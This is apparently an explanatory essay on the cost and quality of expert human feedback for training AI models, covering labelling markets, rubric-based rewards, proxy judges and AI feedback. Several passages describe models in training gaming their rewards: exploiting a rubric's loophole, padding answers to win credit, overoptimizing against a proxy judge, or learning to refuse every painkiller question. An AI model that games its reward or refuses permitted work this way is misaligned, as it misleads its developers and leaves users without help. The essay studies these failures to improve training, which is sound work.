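Suppose a developer wants pharmacists to grade 100,000 answers about drug interactions (a number taken from an experiment in the next section). At 15 minutes per answer, the work would take 25,000 hours and, at $111 an hour, cost about $2.8 million.

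The developer also has to pay the supplier. In June 2026 Mercor had gross sales at an annual rate of $2 billion, or about $5.5 million a day, and paid its contractors about $4 million a day. If those figures are comparable, a customer pays roughly $1.37 for every dollar an expert receives, and the gradings cost $3.8 million.

One grading per answer may not be enough. Jha found that two experts in the MultiPref dataset gave different verdicts on about half the comparisons. If pharmacists disagreed as often about gradings, and the developer asked a third to settle each disagreement, every answer would need 2.5 gradings on average. The job would then take 62,500 hours and cost about $9.5 million. That is a lot for a university laboratory, but at the November rate Mercor's customers together spend that much in a little over a day.

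### When people run out before money does

How long this takes depends on how many pharmacists sign up and how many hours they can spare. Fortune (2026) reports that some Mercor contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. El Cronista describes a hospital doctor, Melania Poonacha, who works 50 to 60 hours a week on night shifts and about 10 hours for Mercor on her days off. A thousand pharmacists working 10 hours a week would finish 25,000 hours of grading in two and a half weeks. The United States has more than 300,000 pharmacists, so the developer would need to recruit about one in 300.

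Some obscure-sounding fields can also supply hundreds of people. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a company that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer specialist questions. One question for biologists was how best to test thousands of genetic variants linked to heart disease on a budget of less than $50,000. Each question took about two hours, so an answer cost about $200.

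The sum looks very different for a truly rare speciality. Suppose only 200 people in the world can reliably judge the treatment of a certain inherited kidney disease, one in ten agrees to help, and each of those can spare five hours a week. These numbers are invented, but the pay comes from Advisor Perspectives' headline.

| | Pharmacists | Kidney specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 300,000 | 200 |
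| People recruited | 1,000 | 20 |
| Hours per person per week | 10 | 5 |
| Pay per hour | $111 | $1,000 |
| Pay for 25,000 hours | $2.8 million | $25 million |
| Time needed | 2.5 weeks | 250 weeks |

A large developer could find $25 million more easily than it could wait nearly five years. Higher pay could attract more specialists, but even if all 200 agreed to do the work, it would still take 25 weeks, and training more specialists takes longer than that. Developers also don't share their data, so if six of them each wanted 100,000 gradings from the same 20 people, the work would take almost 29 years.

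The developer's best response is to ask for fewer gradings. The 20 specialists could complete 2,000 in five weeks, at a cost of $500,000. Gao and colleagues' reward models learned nothing useful from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, but a model that already has the medical knowledge may need fewer, as Med-PaLM did. For a job of this size, neither money nor the supply of experts is a serious limit in common professions, but in rare ones the shortage of experts causes delays.

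### How finely does expertise divide?

The US Department of Labor's O*NET database divides the workforce into 923 occupations. Collecting 100,000 gradings for each would take 23 million hours of work and, at Mercor's average pay, cost about $2.6 billion before the supplier's share. Mercor's customers now spend more than that in a year. Mercor's 30,000 contractors, working 8.4 hours a week each, would need about 21 months to finish the gradings, if they had the right mix of skills.

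O*NET also divides the occupations into 18,797 tasks. If a model needed 100,000 gradings for every task, the labels would cost $52 billion and take the same workforce about 36 years. Which of the two totals applies depends entirely on how far training on one task carries over to others. If learning to check prescriptions also helps a model advise patients, a developer can buy labels by the occupation. Otherwise the developer needs labels for each task, and even the current market is much too small to supply them.

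These totals also assume that a developer has to buy the labels only once, but medical advice changes, and labels on an old model's answers may not cover a new model's mistakes.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* suggests that developers have not tried to cover every occupation evenly. Its researchers used a language model to match each question in 29 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) to tasks in O*NET. They counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it. The benchmarks cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks, or about 5%, and 208 of the 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

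| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Law | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

The map counts tests, not training data, and a developer may hold a lot of private data on a job that no public benchmark covers. The map also omits many existing tests. Mercor included only tests that ask a model to carry out a task instead of answering a question, excluded those that the best models already pass, and limited how many it took from each job family. The resulting list of 29 is inevitably incomplete, and Mercor calls the results provisional. Mercor also sells benchmarks and training data, so it benefits if customers conclude that more are needed.

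Even so, the pattern suggests that a lack of experts is not the main reason for the gaps. The benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, even though a language model could help about equally with all three jobs. Legal secretaries are easier to find and cheaper to hire than lawyers. Coverage rises with the total wages paid in an occupation, which suggests that developers and researchers start where the most money is.

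### Less time, less pay and who stays

A supplier can find enough people and still get poor work from them. Nearly every worker whom The Verge and New York Magazine interviewed said that demands rose as a project went on, while the time allowed and the pay fell. One retail expert had to write requests for business software that a model would fail to carry out. Her target time per task dropped from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Another worker moved to a project where she still wrote rubrics but also had to find prompts the model failed on, with no extra time and for $8 an hour less.

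Some people responded by working unpaid. Mercor's contractors install software that tracks their working time, and a television producer told the reporters that he switched it off while reading instructions so that he would seem faster. Unpaid hours make the records understate how long careful work takes. If managers set target times from those records, the next cut to the targets will look reasonable.

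These accounts come from people who agreed to talk, mostly under false names, so they can't show how common the problems are. The reporters also didn't measure whether the labels got worse, though they probably did, at least for difficult cases. A pharmacist with 15 minutes can look up how a drug affects the kidneys and check the dose, but with only seven minutes has to rely more on memory. That makes it more likely that the pharmacist will quickly judge the answer by whether it sounds right, which the developer was paying to avoid.

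Pay cuts can also change who does the work. Arshom Foroutan, a doctor who works for Mercor, told Fast Company that Mercor's rate matches what he earns as a doctor. Kozak earns as much from 20 hours of training AI as from 40 hours of social work. After a 24% cut, like the one that followed the Meta project, Kozak would still earn about one and a half times her hourly pay as a social worker, but Foroutan would earn more from extra shifts as a doctor. The people with the best alternatives leave first, and in some fields they are probably the best experts. The communications expert in Bianet's report quit after a little over two months because she thought her time was better spent looking for reliable consulting work.

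The supply of experts also depends on the job market. The Verge and New York Magazine describe hiring in the United States as the weakest in decades, apart from the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, and many of the workers they interviewed had lost their jobs or most of their income. These workers may be excellent, but a supplier that relies on unemployed professionals could lose many of them if hiring recovers.

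Legal disputes may put off other experts. Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims about unpaid waiting time, contractors' legal status and distressing material. Surge is being sued for allegedly withholding wages. Contractors sued Mercor after a security breach exposed recordings of interviews and images of workers' screens.

### Labels that come from a chatbot

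All the large data suppliers forbid labellers to use AI, because customers are paying for human expertise, but some labellers use it anyway. A Mercor spokeswoman acknowledged the company had caught contractors using AI to critique AI, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. The retail expert whose target fell to three and a half hours turned off her tracking software and asked two chatbots how to word a request that they couldn't carry out. She then asked another to check whether her prompt sounded machine-written and, if so, to make it sound more human.

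Nobody knows how often experts use chatbots to produce their labels, since suppliers can count only the people they catch. A chatbot's label may be fine on questions that chatbots usually get right, but developers mainly hire experts for the questions that models get wrong.

Suppose an honest pharmacist is right about such questions 90% of the time, while a pharmacist who copies a chatbot is right 10% of the time. If a share c of them copy, the share of correct labels is

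0.9 · (1 − c) + 0.1 · c = 0.9 − 0.8c

If one pharmacist in five copies from a chatbot, 74% of the labels are correct. If one in two does, the figure falls to 50%, which is no better than chance when choosing between two answers. If more than half do, training on those choices would reinforce the model's mistakes, even though the developer is paying $111 an hour for the labelling. Asking several pharmacists about each answer wouldn't help much if they used the same chatbot.

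The retail expert's task was partly protected against copying, because the developer can run each request and see whether the model fails, whoever wrote the request. The developer can't check the rubric or the reference answer this way, so a supplier has most reason to watch for copying in those.

### Why experts disagree

When two pharmacists grade the same answer differently, the cause may be carelessness, an unclear instruction or a real difference of professional opinion. More careful hiring helps with carelessness. Clear instructions are the supplier's responsibility, and The Verge and New York Magazine found many complaints about them. Lawyers, designers and scientists described managers in their twenties who gave contradictory instructions. When one worker asked for guidance on Slack, the reply was a picture of a dog with the caption "Use your judgment". Rubrics also kept changing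 on the project that Bianet describes. If half the pharmacists deduct two points for a missing warning and the other half deduct five because the rubric changed, the reward model will learn from a difference unrelated to medicine.

Real differences of opinion are harder to deal with. One pharmacist might tell the man with the bad back to avoid ibuprofen entirely, while another might allow a single dose. A third pharmacist can break the tie, but the result may only reflect that pharmacist's own opinion. If the developer records how the opinions split, the model can at least learn that the question is open.

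According to Gold, Mercor's experts discuss their rubrics with a team from the same field before using them to grade answers. This should reduce careless disagreement, because the team has to agree on what matters before anyone gives a score. It could also hide real disagreement. If the most senior pharmacist on a team persuades the others to leave a point out, the grades will be consistent, but nobody reading them will know that anyone objected.

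### Errors in tests that experts wrote

Companies rarely publish the training data they buy, so the best evidence on experts' mistakes comes from public test sets. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 very hard questions that Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, gathered from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research non-profit, concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the reference answers to the chemistry and biology questions without images. The exam's makers later put the figure for those subjects at about 18%.

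FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians, had similar trouble. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that built and maintains it, issued a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Missing conditions count as errors, so the answer to a flawed problem was not necessarily wrong.

Both are test sets, and the error rate in training data could be higher or lower. It could be higher because test sets are small and public, which gives their makers good reason to check them carefully, while few outsiders will see a private set of 100,000 gradings. But grading an answer about ibuprofen is much easier than writing a problem at the frontier of mathematics, so graders may make fewer errors.

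Developers also raise the error rate when they keep only the questions that models fail. Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and data suppliers now pay for such questions too. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, of which 30 have a wrong reference answer, and a model answers 90% of the other 970 correctly. It fails 97 of those. It also appears to fail nearly all of the 30 faulty questions, because its correct answers don't match the reference answers. The developer keeps about 127 questions, of which about 24% are faulty, compared with 3% of those the experts wrote.

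| Sound questions the model gets right | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 30 | 6% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
| 99% | 10 | 30 | 76% |

The experts are equally careful in every row. As the model improves, the filter removes more of the sound questions but keeps the faulty ones, so the developer has to spend more on checking each remaining question. Training on the last set would mostly penalize the model for correct answers.

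Checking answers takes time, which makes deadlines harder to meet. FutureHouse pointed out that the exam's reviewers did not have to verify an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. A biologist who needs two hours to answer a question is unlikely to be able to confirm someone else's answer in five minutes. If proper review takes half as long as writing and is paid at the same rate, a $200 answer costs $300, so a supplier competing on price has a reason to skip the review.

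### The suppliers' reply

Mercor says it addresses these worries by selecting carefully, checking the work and paying well. Applicants take a video interview with an AI system that adapts its questions to their field, and Mercor's staff review the results. Kozak found that the AI interviewer asked probing questions about a case, like those she was used to from her supervisors. Mercor also runs background checks and asks a small percentage of applicants to share their screens. Bianet reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants.

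A low acceptance rate doesn't show that a selection process works. Suppose 300 of 10,000 applicants are real experts, and the interview passes 40% of the experts and 1% of everyone else. The company then admits 120 experts and 97 other people. Its acceptance rate is 2.2%, but only 55% of those admitted are experts, and it has rejected 180 other experts. Bianet describes rejected applicants with doctorates who could see no pattern in who got through, though people who fail an interview often say that. A company can also check a pharmacist's licence, but it has no similar credential to check for an expert in teenage humour, a role one data company has advertised.

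The evidence for review is better, though it mostly concerns how suppliers organize the work. El Cronista, The Verge and New York Magazine describe separate groups who write tasks, grade rubrics and check answers. A second person who knows the subject should catch many mistakes, but how many depends on whether reviewers have enough time and can disagree with the first grader without missing their own targets.

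The claim is partly true on pay. An average of $111 an hour is well above the industry's $31. Workers who joined Mercor when it was recruiting heavily told The Verge and New York Magazine that it treated them better than other platforms did. Former managers at data companies said suppliers often start with good conditions, which get worse as they compete for contracts from about half a dozen large buyers. Mercor now has more than 100 customers, which could reduce that pressure.

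The suppliers' strongest evidence may be that their customers keep buying from them. A large AI laboratory can train one model with a batch of expert data and another without it, and compare the two, so it would probably stop buying data that didn't help. Mercor says that it has more than doubled its customer base in a year. This demand is good evidence that the data is useful on average, but weaker evidence that the labels are correct in difficult cases, because a laboratory may measure progress with expert-written tests that contain the same mistakes.

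A developer could check quality directly by picking 400 of the 100,000 gradings at random and paying two independent pharmacists to grade those answers again with no time limit. Even if each pharmacist spent the full 15 minutes on every answer, the audit would take 200 hours and cost about $22,000, less than 1% of the original bill. If a fifth of the gradings were wrong, the estimated error rate would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points. Repeating the audit each time the supplier tripled the workforce or shortened the deadline would show whether quality had fallen, which the suppliers' figures and the workers' complaints cannot do.

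## Can a little expert work be made to go further?

An expert's grading normally covers one answer and helps with one step of training, which is why the earlier estimate put 100,000 gradings at 25,000 hours of pharmacists' time. A developer can manage with far less expert time if experts write down their reasons, because a model can then apply those reasons to answers that no expert reads. The developer can also reserve the experts' time for the answers that most need it.

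### From a rubric to a reward

A pharmacist might write the rubric below to grade answers to the man with the bad back, who wants to take ibuprofen with lisinopril and a diuretic. Answer A is the dangerous one from earlier, which says he can take ibuprofen with food as long as his blood pressure stays normal. Answer B says to avoid it because the three drugs together could harm his kidneys, and suggests paracetamol instead.

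| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the three drugs together can damage the kidneys | 5 | No | Yes |
| Avoids treating normal blood pressure as proof of safety | 5 | No | Yes |
| Asks how well his kidneys work | 4 | No | No |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | 3 | No | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent attention | 2 | No | No |
| Says to take any ibuprofen with food | 1 | Yes | No |
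| Total | 20 | 1 | 13 |

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn this kind of result into a reward with a simple formula:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Answer A gets 1/20, or 0.05, and answer B gets 13/20, or 0.65. A separate model, called the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

In their experiments, the model in training wrote 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose ten of the 16 answers resemble A, four resemble B, and two are like B but also ask about his kidneys, which raises their reward to 0.85. The average reward is 0.30. Training then makes the ten bad answers less likely and the other six more likely, especially the two best. If this question comes up ten times in training, the judge applies the rubric to 160 answers. A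 pharmacist would need 40 hours to grade that many at 15 minutes each, but perhaps only an hour or two to write the rubric.

This rubric has a hole in it, though. None of the criteria requires an answer to advise against ibuprofen. An answer could explain the danger, ask about his kidneys, suggest paracetamol, list the symptoms and then add that a week of ibuprofen with food is fine. It would score 20 out of 20, and training would push the model towards it. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, warn that partial credit can go to confidently wrong answers, and their version of the formula allows for a penalty:

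reward = share of required criteria met + α · share of bonus criteria met − β · share of penalty criteria broken

If β is 1 and the only penalty is for permitting the ibuprofen, the answer that had full marks drops to 1 − 1 = 0.

Partial credit is still useful. A model that meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time, independently, meets all 20 in only 36% of its answers. An all-or-nothing reward would treat the other 64% as equally bad, although most of them miss one or two criteria. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, argue similarly for scoring several weighted criteria separately. They also give the judge reference material that the model in training never sees.

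Rubrics extend reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that already works well where a program can check the answer. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this method is equivalent to using a rubric with a single criterion that a program checks. A developer can use both methods. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study that used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either kind of reward alone.

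### How much do rubrics help?

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 clinical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall scores | 23.9% |
| A judge's scores after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
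| A judge's scores using the doctors' rubrics | 34.8% |

The judge scored 10.9 points higher with the rubrics than it did unaided, and 7.8 points higher when it was shown a good reference answer instead. A reference answer is usually quicker to write than a rubric, so it may be the better use of an expert's first half hour. Rubrics that another model derived from reference answers did about as well as the rubrics doctors wrote.

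The test somewhat favours rubrics, because it grades answers with the same kind of rubric that the model trained on. In the main experiments, the same small model also judged answers in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, avoids this problem because it is multiple-choice. On it, the best rubric method scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's overall scores. Models wrote the rubrics in that experiment.

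The researchers got worse results when they used the same general criteria for every question, such as being concise and containing correct information, than when they used rubrics written for each question. Rubrics save an expert time on grading, but the expert still has to write a new one for each question, because a rubric about ibuprofen and kidneys can't be used to grade an answer about vaccines.

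Choosing the exact weights seems to matter less. In a test with model-written rubrics, removing the labels that ranked criteria by importance changed the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The best results came from letting the judge read the whole rubric and give a single score out of ten, instead of adding up fixed weights. Removing the criteria about common mistakes made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because predicting a model's typical mistakes takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. If so, that would be a good reason to have a pharmacist write those criteria.

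Rubrics also make it possible to use smaller, cheaper judges. A judge with 7 billion parameters benefited most and nearly matched larger ones. If the pharmacist has already written down how the three drugs interact, the judge only has to check whether an answer mentions the danger.

Gunjal and colleagues did this work at Scale AI, which sells expert data. Scale AI also promotes training with rubrics to businesses for tasks such as legal analysis, so it benefits commercially from the result.

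### Writing criteria that a judge can apply

A judge may interpret a criterion differently from the expert who wrote it. Mehta and colleagues describe a criterion that a poem should avoid alliteration. The judge objected to the words "his heart" until the expert specified that alliteration meant repeating stressed initial consonants. Similarly, an answer telling the man that his kidneys will be fine would earn credit under a criterion that it must "mention the kidneys".

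To catch such problems, each expert grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict. The expert then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. A pharmacist could take an answer that warns about kidney damage, delete the warning and check whether the verdict changes. These checks take time for each criterion, but without them, a criterion that the judge applies wrongly would affect every answer it grades.

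Mehta and colleagues had experts write 1,000 prompts in this way, each with 10 to 40 criteria. A second expert reviewed each prompt, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 of the prompts. On the rest, the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost matching the score of a model from the same family that was about 60 times larger but hadn't had this training. On AdvancedIF, a test from Meta whose rubrics were written by different people, the share of tasks on which it met every criterion rose from 28.2% to 36.6%. It also gained 10.1 points on a test of longer conversations, although every training prompt was a single message.

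This is a large improvement from a small dataset, but we can learn little from it about specialist knowledge. Business writing and scheduling made up 61% of the training prompts. Both outside tests measure how well a model keeps track of instructions, so the training may have taught the model to apply existing abilities to many requirements at once. The 8.4-point gain comes from a single training run, and the study did not compare the experts' rubrics with ones written by laypeople or models under the same conditions. Mehta and colleagues all work at Surge AI, another company that sells expert data.

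### Correcting the judge during training

Even a careful pharmacist can't predict every fault that training will bring out. The man's model might start attaching a list of 40 emergency symptoms to every answer because the rubric gives credit for mentioning them. Someone has to notice this and change what the judge rewards.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, bring the expert back at intervals to do this. They tested the idea on two tasks that no program can check. One model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Another, Claude Haiku 4.5, planned the first experiment for research proposals in AI safety. A stronger model from Anthropic's Claude Opus family played the part of the expert in each case, and a copy of the model in training served as a cheap stand-in for the expert, or proxy. The procedure has five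 steps:

1. The expert reads a batch of answers, writes a detailed critique of each and gives it a score from 0 to 100.
2. The developer uses these gradings to improve the proxy, either by fine-tuning it or by changing its instructions.
3. The model trains against the proxy, which scores every new answer.
4. Training stops once the model starts to overoptimize and the expert's scores fall.
5. The expert comments on fresh answers, the developer updates the proxy, and training resumes.

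When the proxy relied on new instructions alone, Ye and Benton collected about 100 expert gradings after every 50 training steps and updated the proxy if the expert's scores had clearly fallen. They checked often because a model that had overoptimized was hard to repair. Fine-tuned proxies were more robust, so the researchers updated those on a fixed schedule, every 250 to 800 steps.

For comparison, they trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings. That raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured the cheaper methods by the performance gap recovered, the share of that full gain which a method achieves:

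performance gap recovered = (score with the cheaper method − starting score) / (score with full expert grading − starting score)

A method that raised the story score by 19.5 points would have recovered 50% of the gap. Recovering 100% means doing as well as full expert grading, which isn't the same as writing a perfect story.

| Proxy | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Given only the expert's original instructions | 8% | 39% |
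| Given a rubric or examples from the expert's gradings | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer gradings | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's gradings | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For research plans, the saving from better instructions is less impressive than it looks. The proxy recovered 39% of the gap using the original instructions and no advice from the expert, although the researchers used expert gradings to decide when to stop. Rubrics based on the expert's comments did no better. This may be because Haiku 4.5 could already roughly judge what makes a good plan without extra guidance.

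Most of the expert's work in the rubric experiments went into checking the rubrics. Each rubric drew on only ten graded answers, but the researchers used 800 or more to choose between candidate rubrics, and more again to detect overoptimization. The story experiment used about 3,000 in total. A developer who plans only for the ten answers that go into a rubric could therefore underestimate the expert work needed by a factor of hundreds.

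Rubrics also stopped helping after the first update. The model's stories came to earn nearly the maximum score from the proxy, and changing the instructions did little to separate good stories from bad ones. Fine-tuning kept helping over several rounds, but it needed a large first batch. Training the story proxy on a small number of gradings made it agree less with the expert than before, and Ye and Benton needed thousands to reverse this. The 2,000 gradings that 20 kidney specialists could produce in the earlier example might be too few for fine-tuning.

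The expert has to return throughout training to see the new kinds of mistakes that appear, as one of Ye and Benton's tests shows. They retrained the story model from the beginning with proxies from different rounds, one at a time. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the one from the first round, which had learned only from the untrained model's stories, did not. Bai and colleagues' weekly updates to Anthropic's early assistant served the same purpose.

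### Why comments work better than scores

Ye and Benton also trained a story proxy on the expert's scores alone. It had as many gradings as any of their fine-tuned proxies, starting with 20,000, but the model overoptimized against it within 200 steps in every round. Another proxy, trained on the expert's written comments without the scores, started with 3,000 gradings and recovered about 80% of the gap. A proxy trained on the same number of comments with scores recovered the same share.

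A score, like a verdict, doesn't show why the expert preferred one answer to another. If a pharmacist gives answer A 10 out of 100 and answer B 80, the proxy could learn that danger to the kidneys matters, or that answers should begin with a refusal. If it learns the rule about refusals, reinforcement learning can exploit that, perhaps by making the model refuse every question about painkillers. A written explanation from the pharmacist makes the proxy much less likely to learn the wrong rule.

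To learn from comments without scores, the proxy first uses the expert's comments on an answer to write its own grading. The developer discards gradings that refer to the comments, then trains the proxy to produce the rest from the answer alone. This teaches it to look for the same faults in answers without comments.

The proxy trained on comments wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the other gave a score straight away. Some of the difference between them may therefore come from the extra reasoning rather than the comments.

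Writing a critique also takes longer than giving a score. If pharmacists could write a useful critique in the 15 minutes that the earlier estimate allowed, a tenfold reduction in the number of labels would cut their pay for the job from $2.8 million to $280,000. If a critique took 45 minutes, their pay would fall only to $840,000, and the threefold reduction that recovered the full gap for stories would save no money.

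The biggest uncertainty is whether the results would hold for human experts. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story several times, its scores typically varied by only 4 or 5 points out of 100. Human experts often disagree with one another, as they did in the MultiPref dataset, so a proxy may need many more comments to learn from them. The research-plan experiment also paired two models from the same company, which may have made it unusually easy for the proxy to learn from the expert's criticism. Ye and Benton studied two tasks and ran each method only once or twice.

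### People guiding machine labels

Real human labels played a similar role in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at the Chinese company Skywork AI collected 40 million public comparisons of varying quality and kept 26 million to train reward models. People could check only a small part of the data, so they labelled a "gold" set, and language models labelled a much larger "silver" set using the gold labels as a guide.

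The system repeatedly looked for its own weak points. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and searched for unlabelled comparisons similar to those it found difficult. If the reward model chose the wrong answer in a gold comparison, they retrieved eight similar ones. If it was right, the number depended on its confidence p:

number retrieved = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

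The reward model's correct choices led to four more comparisons when its confidence was 60% and one when it was 90%. The language models then labelled these comparisons, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide. So if the reward model wrongly preferred the answer that allowed the man to take ibuprofen, a pharmacist's correction could guide the labels on eight more questions about drugs and kidneys.

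After eight rounds and about a million comparisons, the process continued without people. Reward models, including one trained only on the gold labels, helped determine which remaining comparisons to keep or relabel. In an early version of the dataset, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 of the selected comparisons beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding 12 million unselected comparisons did not improve on the starting model.

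People were essential to this. In a test of the first round, filtering the data with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points over machine labelling alone. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to use the latest reasoning models of 2025 as labellers on this scale, and today's models might do better unaided.

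The labellers' tools made a surprisingly large difference. In another test, the same people labelled three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions.

| What the labellers had | Gain in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for that comparison | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure for checking | 3.2 |

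The 0.4-point gain could be chance, because reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test. The 3.2-point gain is much too large to explain that way. Labellers had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code, but they remained responsible for the verdict. Someone who looked up ibuprofen and lisinopril would probably find the warning about kidneys within a minute. For questions like this, a developer may get more from giving ordinary labellers time and a reliable reference than from hiring pharmacists to answer them. Pharmacists can then work on the cases that references don't settle.

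### Sending experts the disputed cases

Those cases could be hard to find among thousands of answers. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking for the ones on which models disagree. The experts in the study were two experienced mathematics teachers with doctorates, who had spent six months developing a codebook that defined 29 teaching moves. Models used the codebook to label each thing a tutor said in lessons.

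The researchers took an early version and gave it to six models from different companies, which labelled 6,595 remarks. For each remark, they calculated

disagreement = −Σ p · log₂ p / log₂ 6

where p is the share of the models that chose a particular label. The result is 0 when all six agree and 1 when all six give different labels. A five-to-one split gives 0.25 and an even split between two labels gives 0.39.

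Each teacher labelled 60 disputed remarks and explained why, which took nearly three hours. Another model used the explanations to revise the codebook. The six models then applied the revised version to 4,032 other remarks, and the researchers compared the models' combined labels with the teachers' labels.

| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | 53.1% |
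| Revised by a model, with teachers editing its proposals | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Revised using teachers' answers to general questions | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Revised using teachers' labels and reasons for disputed remarks | 64.9% |
| Developed by the teachers over six months | 57.8% |

Teachers contributed most to the best codebook by explaining decisions about particular cases, while their edits to a model's proposed rules achieved almost nothing. This fits Ye and Benton's finding that written reasons are more useful than verdicts. A pharmacist would probably contribute more by explaining why the case of the man with the bad back differs from a healthy patient's than by correcting a model's general rules about painkillers.

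But three hours of work didn't really replace six months. Each teacher estimated that they had already spent about 300 hours on the project, and the teachers had agreed on labels for the 4,032 test remarks before explaining the disputed ones. They also did the most successful exercise last, after practising on the others. He and colleagues used the results to improve labelling instructions, not to train a model.

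The experiment also had no group of randomly chosen remarks, so we don't know whether the teachers' reasons would have helped just as much on 120 of those. The models did make more mistakes where they disagreed, so disagreement is a useful sign of difficulty.

Ye and Benton did include random selection. They also tried choosing the stories on which the proxy's repeated scores varied most, and those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. Neither method made the revised proxy agree better with the expert than random selection did. They tested this only for proxies that received new instructions, which could use just five or ten examples at a time, so choosing stories carefully might still help with fine-tuning.

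The two studies may not conflict. Perhaps the whole gain came from the teachers' explanations and none from the selection. Or selection may help more when experts are drawing boundaries between categories. A disputed remark can show that the codebook has no rule for telling two teaching moves apart, and one explanation can supply that rule. But a short story with uncertain scores may be mediocre in several ways, and comments on it may not settle how to grade the next one. Advice about drug interactions is probably more like the teaching example, since a pharmacist can often state exactly when a combination becomes unsafe.

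Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. If all six models' answers allow the man to take ibuprofen, his case gets a score of 0 and no pharmacist sees it. Suppose models disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 answers, and 30% of those are wrong, compared with 5% of the rest (both rates are invented). A pharmacist who checks the disputed answers finds 300 mistakes, four times as many as in a random 1,000, but misses 450 among the answers on which the models agree. The developer should also give the pharmacist some randomly chosen answers, to estimate how many mistakes the models share.

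## Can AI feedback and automatic checks replace human labels?

Every method discussed so far uses an expert, if only to write a rubric or explain a few disputed cases. A developer can also try to do without one by having another model judge the answers, having a program check them, or having a model write the tasks, sample answers and grading criteria. All of these cost far less than hiring a pharmacist, but the developer still needs another source for the knowledge a pharmacist would have supplied.

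| Substitute | What gives the verdict or example | Where the expertise comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | A model applying written principles | The judge model's own training, and the people who wrote the principles |
| Automatic checks | A program | Whoever wrote the answer key or test, and the trained model's own successful attempts |
| Synthetic tasks and rubrics | A model | That model's own training, and any documents it works from |

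### Judging by written principles

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote a short list of principles in plain English, called a constitution, which models applied in two stages. First, a model answered prompts meant to draw out something harmful, criticized each answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. Second, the fine-tuned model gave two answers to each prompt, and a judge model used a principle to choose between them. These choices replaced crowdworkers' labels on harmlessness, and the rest of the process was ordinary RLHF. People still supplied the labels on helpfulness.

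Developers can read the probability a judge model assigns to each option, as well as its choice. If the judge gives the ibuprofen warning 80%, the reward model learns to predict 0.8, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a gap of 1.39 between the two options' scores. A single click from a human labeller doesn't show how close the decision was.

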